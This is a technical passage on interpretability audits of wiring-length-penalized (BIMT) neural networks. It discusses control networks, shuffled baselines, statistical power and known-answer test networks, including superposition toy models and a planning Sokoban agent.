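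Neurons and SAE features did not become more class-specific than in the original dense network. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of a class from the rest, the most important neurons in the last block scored 0.853 in the original network and 0.791 after 70% of the weights were removed and the network was retrained. A dense control, which had the extra training but kept its weights, scored 0.773, so the extra training caused the decline. Without that control, an auditor would have blamed the missing weights. SAE features scored 0.687 in the original network, 0.661 in the sparse one and 0.673 in the control.

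These results are consistent with those of Gao and colleagues, whose networks were sparse during most of their training. Zhang suggests that training can organize a computation around sparse connections, whereas removing connections after dense training thins out a computation that is already organized. Golechha and colleagues' cluster-trained networks, which also had smaller circuits, fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it by training Zhang's architecture with sparse weights from scratch.

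The size of a circuit also depends on which units the researcher counts. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated a dense weight matrix $W$ by a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. On several language-model tasks, circuits built from these units met the same targets for sufficiency and necessity with fewer connections than circuits built from transcoder features, although the model predicted text equally well with either replacement. Each comparison used the same network, so the smaller circuits came from the choice of units.

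BIMT applies its penalty from the first training step, so its training is closer to that of Gao and colleagues than to Zhang's. But the penalty leaves many small weights, and the published BIMT networks are far smaller than Gao's or Zhang's. Zhang's result shows that modularity scores can rise without the circuits becoming any simpler, so we can't tell from BIMT's reported scores whether its networks compute more simply.

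## Which networks to compare and what to match

Zhang needed only a dense control to separate the effect of missing weights from the effect of extra training. A BIMT network needs more controls because its training combines sparsity, a distance term and swaps, and any one of these alone could explain a good result.

### The comparison networks

A full audit should include eight kinds of network, all with the same architecture. Each control tests a rival explanation for what the auditor finds in the BIMT network:

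| Network | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Dense, no penalty | Ordinary training already gives this result |
| L1 only | Sparsity is enough |
| L1 with swaps | A better layout is enough |
| L1 with distance, no swaps | The distance term works without swaps |
| Full BIMT | (the network under audit) |
| BIMT with random distances | Unequal penalties are enough, whatever the geometry |
| BIMT with shuffled weights | The sizes of the weights are enough, wherever they sit |
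| Untrained | The architecture or the measuring tool produces the result |

Liu and colleagues trained networks on one small regression problem under five regimes: dense, L1, L1 with swaps, L1 with distance, and BIMT. Nainani used the same five regimes for digits. No published BIMT study seems to include random distances or shuffled weights.

The control trained with L1 and swaps is essentially a plain L1 network with a better layout, because the L1 penalty ignores position. The only other differences come from rounding errors and any optimizer averages that don't move with their neurons. An auditor can therefore make this control by rearranging a trained L1 network. If the two networks score differently on a test that ignores layout, the difference is probably noise. This may be true of the 0.39 difference between Nainani's two L1 networks on the circle task.

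For the random-distance network, the auditor keeps each layer's list of connection lengths but assigns the lengths to connections at random. Shuffling the neurons' positions instead would only produce another ordinary BIMT network, because the neurons start out interchangeable.

With real distances, a neighbour's neighbours are also nearby, which is why geometry favours modules. Random lengths remove this property. Suppose each neuron in a network with 100 neurons per layer has 20 short connections to the next layer. With real distances, a neuron near the middle can reach about 20 neurons through one layer of short connections, 40 through two and 60 through three. With random distances, it can reach 20 through one layer and about 99 through two. If modules still appear in the random-distance network, physical closeness did not cause them.

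### What shuffled weights reveal

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* provides the best model for the shuffled control. Filan and colleagues divided each network's neurons into $k = 12$ clusters and measured how much connection weight crossed between them:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total absolute weight between cluster $i$ and the rest of the network, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the weights attached to each neuron in the cluster. A lower n-cut means stronger clustering. They then shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each copy. Every copy has the same weights as the original in each layer, so any difference in n-cut must come from their arrangement.

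The networks below had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. "Pruned" means Filan and colleagues gradually deleted 90% of the weights during further training.

| Task and training | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Runs more clustered than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no penalty | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, no penalty, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, L1 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
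| Digits, L1, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| 512 related polynomials, L1, pruned | 6.67 | 8.47 | 5 of 5 |
| Random labels, not learned, pruned | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| Random labels, memorized, pruned | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |

Sparsity explains most of the clustering in the pruned digit networks trained without a penalty. Training and pruning lowered the n-cut by about 1.4, from about 10.3 in untrained networks, and shuffling raised it again by only 0.3. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the share of weight that leaves a cluster, which was 74% in the trained networks and 76.5% in their shuffled copies, a small but reliable difference.

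The unpruned L1 networks appeared more clustered than the networks without a penalty but were much less clustered than their own shuffled copies, so the trained scores alone would have been misleading. The shuffled copies were probably more clustered because L1 leaves a few large weights, which must form paths from input to output for the network to work. Shuffling breaks these paths into small, separate groups, which the n-cut formula counts as more clustered. On the polynomials, whose terms recur in many of the outputs, pruned L1 networks were more clustered than their shuffled copies. The effect of L1 therefore depends on the task, so BIMT's results on formulas and digits each need to be compared with their own shuffles.

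Clustering doesn't show that a network has done more than memorize its training data. In networks that memorized the labels of 3,000 random images, the gap between trained and shuffled clustering scores was 0.41, compared with 0.30 in networks that learned to recognize digits. An auditor could also use BIMT to train a network on random labels and see how tidy its diagram looks when it has only memorized.

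Training for clusters can also work largely by changing the sizes of the weights. Filan and colleagues tried a penalty that directly encourages clustering, which lowered the n-cut of unpruned networks from 10.02 to 8.93. But the n-cut of the shuffled copies fell further, from 10.04 to 8.14, and only one network in ten was more clustered than all of its copies. A distance penalty could do the same. BIMT's published modularity scores have no shuffled baseline, so we can't tell from them how much of the modularity comes from how the weights are arranged.

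Even if a network is clearly more clustered than its shuffled copies, that doesn't show where the clusters came from. In another experiment, Filan and colleagues gave the hidden neurons of digit networks random tags before training and strengthened the starting weights between neurons with the same tag. After training and pruning, the networks had an n-cut of 5.75, against 9.20 for their shuffled copies, with no loss of accuracy, even though the tags had nothing to do with digits. BIMT pushes toward local clusters throughout training, so a BIMT network is almost certain to be more clustered than its shuffled copies. Comparing it with the random-distance network is a harder test.

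Ordinary shuffling also needs a correction for BIMT because it assigns weights to idle neurons. Suppose 24 retained weights connect eight live neurons in one layer to eight in the next, and each layer has 32 neurons. Shuffling the whole weight matrix would spread those weights over about 17 neurons in each layer. The auditor should shuffle weights only among the possible connections between live neurons. A stricter version keeps the pattern of retained connections and shuffles only their values. Pruned networks were also more clustered than these stricter copies, so their clustering depends partly on the sizes of the surviving weights.

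The result also depends on the number of clusters. With four, seven or ten clusters, nearly all the pruned networks that Filan and colleagues tested were more clustered than all 320 shuffled copies, but with two clusters none of the 40 were. BIMT diagrams often show two or three modules, so an auditor should choose several cluster counts before seeing the scores and report the results for each.

### Matching loss, weights and neurons

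A network can look simple because it solves the task less well, has few weights or has few live neurons. A fair comparison therefore has to consider task loss, retained weights and live neurons. Worse task performance may partly explain the SAE results on topographic transformers.

Using the same penalty strength $\lambda$ does not make a comparison fair. In BIMT's formula experiments, the layer width is $A = 2$ and the distance between layers is $y_* = 0.1$. Two random positions are on average a third of the width apart, so the average possible connection has a length of about 0.77. If an auditor sets $A = 0$ to get plain L1 without changing $\lambda$, every length becomes 0.1, and the average penalty per unit of weight falls almost eightfold. The L1 network would then be denser because its penalty is weaker.

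The invented figures below show what can go wrong. The last column gives the number of connections in the smallest circuit that reproduces each network's own outputs to the same accuracy.

| Training | $\lambda$ | Loss | Retained weights | Live neurons | Circuit connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 400 | 45 | 80 |
| L1 | 0.003 | 0.020 | 210 | 30 | 40 |
| L1 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 105 | 18 | 21 |
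| BIMT | 0.001 | 0.020 | 200 | 18 | 44 |
| BIMT | 0.003 | 0.040 | 110 | 11 | 24 |

Comparing BIMT with L1 only at the same $\lambda$ would wrongly suggest that the distance term shrinks the circuit. At $\lambda = 0.001$, BIMT's circuit is 45% smaller than L1's, but its loss is twice as high. At an equal loss of 0.020, BIMT's circuit is 10% larger. With 18 live neurons in each network, BIMT's circuit is about twice as large as L1's, but L1 has the higher loss.

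The table also shows why matching networks on loss, weights and neurons at once rarely works. Changing $\lambda$ changes all three together, and the relationship between them differs by regime. The auditor can choose a $\lambda$ that matches one of the three, but can't then control the other two. Changing the network's width or the threshold for retained weights gives more freedom, but then the networks also differ in those settings.

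The practical solution is to train each regime at five or more penalty strengths and plot the outcome, such as circuit size, against loss. The vertical gap between two curves is the difference at equal loss. The auditor then repeats the plot with retained weights on the horizontal axis, and again with live neurons. If BIMT does better on all three plots, the choice of which quantity to match hardly matters. If it does better only at equal numbers of retained weights, its circuits may be smaller because the network performs worse. Loss should be the main comparison, because the claim being tested is that BIMT makes networks easier to understand at the same performance.

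Liu and colleagues' published pruning curves cannot replace these plots. The curves come from varying the pruning threshold within a trained network, so they show how well it tolerates deletion but not what training would have produced under a different penalty.

Counting retained weights also needs a threshold rule that works across regimes. One option is to raise each network's threshold until deleting all weights below it increases the loss by 1%, then report both the threshold and the count.

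### Training runs are the sample

Adding noise of size one millionth to the starting weights changed the wiring of BIMT's modular-addition network. Liu and colleagues conjecture that training passes through many branching points, where a tiny perturbation can lead to a different solution. Different seeds also produced different numbers of modules.

A single diagram is therefore one draw from a range of possible diagrams. Testing it on more images measures that one draw more precisely, but says nothing about the next. If $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation between training runs, $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation between images, $n$ the number of runs and $m$ the number of images per run, the standard error of the average is roughly

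$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{nm}}$$

If an auditor tests one run on 500 images, with standard deviations of $\sigma_r = 0.3$ between runs and $\sigma_i = 2$ between images, the standard error is 0.31. An auditor who ignores the variation between runs would report 0.09. Using 25,000 images would reduce the true error only to 0.30, because more images don't average out differences between runs. Adding classes, neurons or SAE entries from the same network doesn't average them out either.

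Starting every regime from the same initial weights normally makes comparisons more precise. With BIMT it may help less, because networks that start almost identically can still end up with different wiring.

To compare two regimes, the number of runs needed in each is approximately

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

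where $\delta$ is the true difference between the regimes and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per regime, and half a standard deviation takes about 63. For very small samples, the formula is slightly optimistic.

In BIMT's published results, the loss on the two independent formulas was 79 ± 8 with L1 and 74 ± 10 with BIMT, averaged over five seeds. If those margins are standard deviations, confirming a difference of 5 would take about 50 runs per regime. Five runs per regime can reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more. The difference on the nested formula, where the loss was 13 ± 3 with BIMT and 1.8 ± 0.4 with L1, is well above that threshold.

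Auditors have to estimate the spread between runs from a pilot study on the task itself. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* found that the n-cut of pruned networks with ten clusters varied between runs by 0.04 on digits and 0.12 on pictures of clothing, with the same architecture. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about three runs on digits and 22 on clothing. Auditors should also report every run. Filan and colleagues retrained some L2-penalized networks in which small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected, making the n-cut near zero. That was reasonable for their purpose, but in a BIMT audit the penalty itself could produce disconnected groups.

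The amount of training is manageable for BIMT's toy tasks. Four penalized regimes (L1, L1 with distance, BIMT and random distances) at five strengths, with 16 runs at each strength, make 320 networks, and 16 dense ones bring the total to 336. The swapped L1 networks and shuffled copies need no further training. Liu and colleagues report that their experiments usually took minutes on a laptop processor and never more than two hours. At ten minutes each, all 336 networks would take 56 hours.

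### How readable ordinary neurons already are

Several studies from 2026 suggest that ordinary training leaves a penalty less room to improve interpretability than researchers thought, at least in large language models.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a singular or plural verb to match the subject. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and mean-ablated the rest. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost completely, and ablating those 200 instead almost abolished it. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.

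Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they measured ordinary networks at the output of each block of neurons, after a weight matrix has mixed the neurons' signals. Arora and colleagues read the activations before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs. If an auditor measured the dense control after the mixing, BIMT could appear to have a large advantage that did not come from its training.

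In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and another 7% or so have two related functions. On this account, most apparent polysemanticity arises because neurons branch into related topics as they learn. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and car fronts turns out to detect V shapes.

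According to the same essay, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original version of the image classifier InceptionV1. After architectural changes that help deep layers learn, 99–100% were, even though the training data and model size stayed the same. A BIMT network and its controls therefore need identical architectures. Otherwise, an improvement caused by the architecture could be mistaken for an effect of the penalty.

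Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed up with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

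In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but its contribution is the same each time. Auditors therefore have to decide whether they are scoring inputs or outputs before they count polysemantic neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, so a model can have readable neurons and still distribute its computation across many of them.

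Critics mainly object to how Cammarata defines a single job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the definition too loose and thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included. In January 2026, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues) still described polysemanticity as widespread in language models. Nanda also worries that neurons could matter in combinations that nobody would guess from their separate meanings, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports, and this objection applies equally to a tidy BIMT diagram.

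The apparent progress since 2023 is hard to measure for a similar reason. An earlier project led by Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that comparing this with 90% in Qwen3-32B is not like for like. It is fairer to compare the earlier figure with Cammarata's newer result on GPT-2 XL, which finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Even there, the tools and the standard changed between the two counts. An auditor should therefore score BIMT and dense neurons in one batch, using the same criteria, without telling the scorer which network each neuron came from.

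These percentages may not carry over to dense networks as small as the BIMT controls, so the auditor has to measure the baseline directly. If the baseline is high, detecting an improvement takes more runs. Suppose each network has nine live neurons in the layer of interest, each with an independent chance of having a single job. Showing that a penalty raises that chance from 50% to 90% would take two or three runs per regime, while showing a rise from 90% to 95% would take about 48.

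## Checking the audit on known hidden computation

An audit may find nothing hidden because the diagram is accurate or because the tools missed something. The detection rate, $d$, is the share of networks with hidden computation that the audit flags. The false-alarm rate, $f$, is the share of networks without any that it flags anyway. If $\pi$ is the probability of hidden computation before the audit, the probability after a clean result is

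$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 50% and $f$ is 10%. A clean result lowers the probability of hidden computation to 10% if the audit detects 90% of cases, but only to 36% if it detects half of them.

An auditor can measure these rates only on known-answer networks, whose internal computation researchers have already established. Hand-built networks have the most certain answers. Adler and Shavit's construction for computing ANDs in superposition makes no errors, and several copies can run in sequence, so it could test whether a tool can trace shared computation through many steps. But training may never produce weights like these, so the trained networks below are more realistic. Together they can test whether an audit detects computation in superposition, recovers known features, untangles polysemantic neurons and finds hidden search. No published study appears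 to have trained any of them with a wiring-length penalty.

### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Its error was lower than 50 neurons could achieve by handling 50 inputs and ignoring the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to a quirk of the design. The network represented its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. A little of each input therefore leaked into the other outputs, so the neurons were in effect learning

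$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the leakage. The advantage grew with the size of $M$ and vanished without it.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the network to minimize the average fourth power of the error (L4 loss) instead of the average square (L2 loss). Each input is zero 98% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. Heimersheim had also worked on the earlier critique.

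The exponent matters because superposition replaces a few large errors with many small ones. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.01 respectively. L4 loss therefore favours a network that makes small errors on every feature over one that ignores some features entirely.

With L2 loss, the network learned half the features perfectly and ignored the others. On positive inputs, the mean squared error is 0 for a perfect feature and 1/3 for an ignored one, so the ratio of the standard deviation across features to the mean should be 1. The measured ratio was 0.999. With L4 loss the ratio was 0.031, so the network handled all 100 features about equally well. Exponents from 2.5 to 8 gave similar results. The best baseline without superposition had about 26 times the L4 loss of the trained network.

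The solution gives each feature a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that the feature strongly excites through weights of about 0.34. The feature weakly inhibits the other neurons through weights of about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, but two codewords share only about half a neuron on average. The output weights closely match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them. Each output is about 19% too small, which also shrinks the false signals that an active feature sends to the other outputs.

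Two experiments support this account. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's codeword neurons, and the second feature's output was the largest in every pair they tested. They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output weights. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the original. This shows that the description is sufficient to build a working network, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the weights. The best hand-designed code, which gave every neuron an equal share of the codewords and kept their overlaps small, had 1.12 times the original loss. Random codes with small overlaps had 1.36 times. When the researchers did not minimize the overlaps, both equal-share and random codes had at least 1.67 times the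 original loss.

*Compressed Computation* objects to earlier toy models on the grounds that computation in superposition is hard to distinguish from other ways of compressing a calculation when the hidden layer is narrower than the input. The objection also applies to the L4 network, but its output layer is linear, so the bend at zero in each output must come from the shared neurons. The code also resembles the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed on theoretical grounds in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). The variation in the large input weights and the slight departure of the output weights from the pseudoinverse remain unexplained. The network is therefore a good test of whether a tool finds the codewords, but not of whether it explains every weight.

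A working SAE should find about 100 effective features in the 50 neurons, with most directions spread over five to seven neurons. Removing one neuron should shrink about 11 outputs by roughly 18% each. The L2 version is a good negative control because it has the same architecture and task but no shared computation. Braun and colleagues' original network is a useful test for false positives because researchers have already mistakenly concluded that it computes 100 ReLUs in superposition.

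### Why a wiring penalty could erase the code

To retrain the L4 network as a locality-regularized network, an auditor would space the inputs, neurons and outputs evenly along three rows, add the penalty and allow swaps. The difficulty is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a feature passes through $K$ neurons, with input weights $a$ and output weights $b$, and reaches its output multiplied by $s = Kab$. The smallest possible sum of its weights is

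$$K(a+b) \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{Ks}$$

For a feature with its own neuron, $K$ and $s$ are both 1 and the minimum is 2. For a codeword of 5.5 neurons with $s = 0.81$, the minimum is about 4.2. The whole code therefore needs a total weight of at least 420, while the solution that ignores half the features needs only 100.

Distance widens the gap, because a direct connection has length 0.1 in the geometry of BIMT's formula experiments, while a randomly placed one averages 0.77. With these lengths, the penalty is about $320\lambda$ for the code and $10\lambda$ for the direct solution. The code's advantage in L4 loss is about 0.001, because the inputs are usually zero. The code therefore has a lower total loss than the direct solution only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.000003, and the smallest $\lambda$ in the BIMT experiments was more than 300 times larger.

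Even a weak locality penalty would push each codeword onto neighbouring neurons, which increases the overlap between codewords. If each group of 20 features used only the 10 nearest neurons, two codewords in the same group would share almost three neurons on average, instead of half a neuron. In the hand-designed codes, overlap increases the loss, so locality and accuracy would conflict.

After retraining, the auditor has to establish the answer again by measuring how evenly the errors are spread, extracting the codewords, repeating the swap experiment and rebuilding the network from three numbers. If the ratio has returned to about 1, the network has probably become another negative control, and counting it as a positive would make the audit look worse than it is.

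### A language model with known neurons

The L4 network has simple inputs and one hidden layer. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a known-answer network that processes language. They trained its five layers on short children's stories. Each layer's feedforward block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire on each word, so the block's output is always a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron.

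This construction guarantees which vectors the network adds, but not that each neuron has a single meaning. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 sampled neurons, and these predicted with 86.6% accuracy when the neurons would fire, where guessing would score 50%. The accuracy was 60.5% for a dense network with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense network of the same width.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. Both had 8,192 dictionary entries and eight active entries at a time, matching the real neurons. For each real neuron, they found the dictionary direction closest to the vector the neuron adds to the output, and averaged the cosine similarities:

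| Method | Similarity to true output vectors | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.465 | 0.038 |
| Transcoder | 0.709 | 0.010 |

The SAE's assumptions about the data were correct and its dictionary was the right size. It still missed most of the true directions by a wide margin, even though it reconstructed the layer with an error under 4%. The transcoder did better in every variant tested, including those with sparsity rules that didn't match the network's.

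The transcoder's score is not high either. A cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the best match among 8,192 uniformly random directions in this 256-dimensional space would average about 0.24. The transcoder's average could also combine common neurons recovered almost perfectly with rare ones missed, as happened in the earlier SAE tests on artificial data. An auditor should report the share of known neurons that a tool recovers with a similarity above a fixed threshold, such as 0.9.

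### Compressing known neurons into mixed ones

Korznikov and colleagues used the same network to produce polysemantic neurons deliberately. They trained a dense "student" layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192 "teacher" neurons in the network's middle layer. The student reproduced the teachers' output with an error of 7.8%. To measure polysemanticity, they recorded how strongly each student neuron fired, on average, when a given teacher neuron was active.

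About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the response to each teacher neuron, and about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of each student neuron's activity. One student neuron combined four unrelated teacher neurons, including one for body parts and another for expressions of time. The student's weights also resembled weighted averages of its teachers' weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

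The figure of 150 may overstate the mixing because it comes from correlations. If two teachers usually fire together, a student neuron that copies one of them will seem to respond to both. Patching in the student's response to one teacher at a time would give a better answer key.

This student is also the easiest of the known-answer networks to retrain with a wiring-length penalty, because it is a single block and its teachers stay fixed. Retraining it only requires remeasuring the mapping between teachers and student neurons. Penalizing the whole transformer would be awkward, because every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so swapping two of the stream's channels would mean reordering weights throughout the network.

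That measurement needs two numbers, because the number of teachers mixed into each student neuron can stay the same even when the code changes considerably. If each teacher activates about 20 student neurons and all 1,024 are live, each student neuron mixes about $20 \times 8{,}192/1{,}024 = 160$ teachers. If the penalty reduced these counts to 10 neurons per teacher and 512 live neurons, the result would still be 160. The auditor should also keep the student's error near 7.8%, because a student that ignores rare teachers would look less mixed.

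### An agent that plans

The best-studied test case for hidden search is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network called a DRC, with three layers that each run three times per move. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, each a grid with one cell per board square. The agent learned to play through reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game.

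Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for three kinds of evidence: plans in the agent's activations, signs that the agent forms and revises them, and evidence that the plans affect its moves. Linear probes on the agent's memory at a single square predicted which way it would next push a box off that square, and did so far better than probes on the board itself. The decoded plans grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and improved when the agent had extra time before its first move.

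The researchers then added the probes' directions to the memory to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. In the last layer, this worked for 80.6% of box routes, compared with 4.1% for random directions of similar size. For the agent's own routes, the figures were 98.8% and 27.8%, but the box result is more convincing because the success rate of random directions on the agent's routes had a standard deviation of 38 points.

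Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found a plan that predicted the agent's box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search, partly because they could not find a probe that read the value of each plan.

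A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) and found a mechanism much closer to search. In 59 of the 96 memory channels, activations mark planned paths. For example, high activation at one square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Some weights extend these paths from boxes and targets. Walls create negative activations that spread back along a blocked path and erase it, and competing directions at the same square suppress each other. When the researchers forced the activations at certain walls to be positive, the agent stopped backtracking and planned a path straight through the wall.

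The value probe probably failed because the agent does not store a preference for short routes as a number. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path's two ends meet first. This documented case is an especially useful test for an audit because a standard tool missed a mechanism that researchers later found through closer study.

To test the channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased their memory but let them recompute their activations from the current board. This removed long-term plans while keeping the activations fairly realistic. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they erased all 59 path channels, 41.3% for a random 37 of them, and 10.5% for the 37 other channels. They also tried to change the agent's next move by editing different parts of its memory:

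| Edited representation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Box direction found by a probe | 82.5% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent direction found by a probe | 20.7% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Channels for the agent's next move | 98.9–99.7% |

The agent-direction probe predicted the agent's moves reasonably well, with an F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and false positives) of 72.3%. The path-channel edits worked better, probably because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

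Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, because it has an internal planning process and something like a learned measure of value. The evidence for the planning process is strong, and they found its main parts in four other training runs. The measure of value is more open to interpretation, since they infer it from how activations spread and compete. An audit should therefore receive separate scores for finding a plan, finding competing plans and finding what chooses between them.

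Early versions of the same agent can serve as negative controls. Bush and colleagues saved a version after every million moves for the first 50 million, and found that the plans became readable around when the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. A good audit should flag the later versions but not the earliest ones.

### Retraining the agent

Liu and colleagues left convolutional networks to future work, so BIMT needs some adaptation here. The same weights apply at every square of the board, which makes channels the natural units to place. A possible penalty is

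$$\lambda \sum_{c,\,c'} d(c,c') \sum_{u,v} |w_{c,c',u,v}|$$

where $d(c,c')$ is the distance between two channels and the inner sum covers the nine weights of the 3 × 3 kernel that connects them. Swapping two channels would mean moving their memories, their gates and every weight that reads from them, including the connections from the last layer back to the first.

For recurrent BIMT networks, Liu and colleagues penalized distance only on connections between hidden neurons and applied plain L1 to everything else. This would be a reasonable starting point. Soligo and colleagues penalized only the network that chose actions and increased the penalty gradually between 20% and 30% of the way through training. Training took 17% longer overall. The Sokoban agent uses the same recurrent layers to choose actions and to estimate future rewards, so the penalty would affect both. It also trained for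 two billion steps, compared with six million frames for Soligo and colleagues' agents.

As the penalty grew, Soligo and colleagues' obstacle networks prioritized the goal over the obstacles. A penalized Sokoban agent might similarly plan less and rely more on simple rules. Before using it as a positive control, the auditor should check that extra thinking time still helps, that probes on the memory still outperform probes on the board, and that editing a plan still changes the route. The auditor must also identify the path channels again. If only some of these checks succeed, the agent no longer has a known answer and should not count toward either rate.

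### A protocol for one small task

A first audit could use the 100-ReLU task with 100 hidden neurons instead of 50. Each feature can then have its own neuron, and an accurate diagram could be 100 narrow columns. But some neurons may still be polysemantic. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* estimates about 25 polysemantic neurons for 100 features and 100 neurons, although for a different task.

Before training anything, the auditor should write down what the connections in the diagram will mean. Here, two lines joining a feature's input and output to one neuron mean that this neuron alone computes the feature. The plan should also specify the rule for retaining connections, the settings for each tool, the number of training runs and the result that would count as hidden computation.

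The next step is to build networks with known answers. The simplest has one neuron per feature. A second kind uses the three-number recipe to place all 100 features on 50 neurons, leaving the rest idle. A third computes features in pairs:

$$A = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad B = \text{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad y_1 = A - B, \quad y_2 = B$$

The first output needs both neurons, because $B$ cancels the part of $A$ that comes from $x_2$. The result is correct unless both features are active with opposite signs. The tools should respond to the three kinds differently:

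| Network | Features per live neuron | Effect of removing one neuron | Two features active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | 1 | One output disappears | No extra error |
| Shared code | 2 | About 11 outputs shrink | Errors where codewords overlap |
| Cancelling pairs | 1 | Removing $B$ loses $y_2$ and lets $x_2$ leak into $y_1$ | Errors when the signs differ |

Counting features with an SAE would miss the cancelling pairs, but ablation should catch them. Someone other than the auditor should build these networks, rearrange their neurons to shorten the wiring, and add small random weights like those BIMT leaves behind. The finished networks should then be mixed with the trained ones. Varying the number of features involved, from two to all 100, shows the smallest amount of hidden computation the audit can detect.

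The auditor should use half of the known-answer networks to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. If the test half includes 40 networks with hidden computation and the audit detects all 40, the detection rate is at least 93%, with 95% confidence. Two false alarms among 40 simple networks would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 15%. The auditor should set thresholds for the audit as a whole, because three independent tools that each falsely flag 5% of simple networks would together falsely flag 14% of them.

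The auditor then trains the BIMT networks and their comparison networks, and runs the same tests on all of them without knowing which is which:

1. Delete the weights below the threshold and compare the outputs input by input, including on inputs with several active features.
2. Train an SAE and a transcoder on the hidden layer, score them on new inputs and compare them with partly frozen versions.
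3. Replace each neuron's activation with its mean, then test pairs and calculate interaction scores.
4. Train probes for each feature inside and outside its module, with control tasks.
5. Use patching to check every feature that the SAE or a probe finds outside its expected place.

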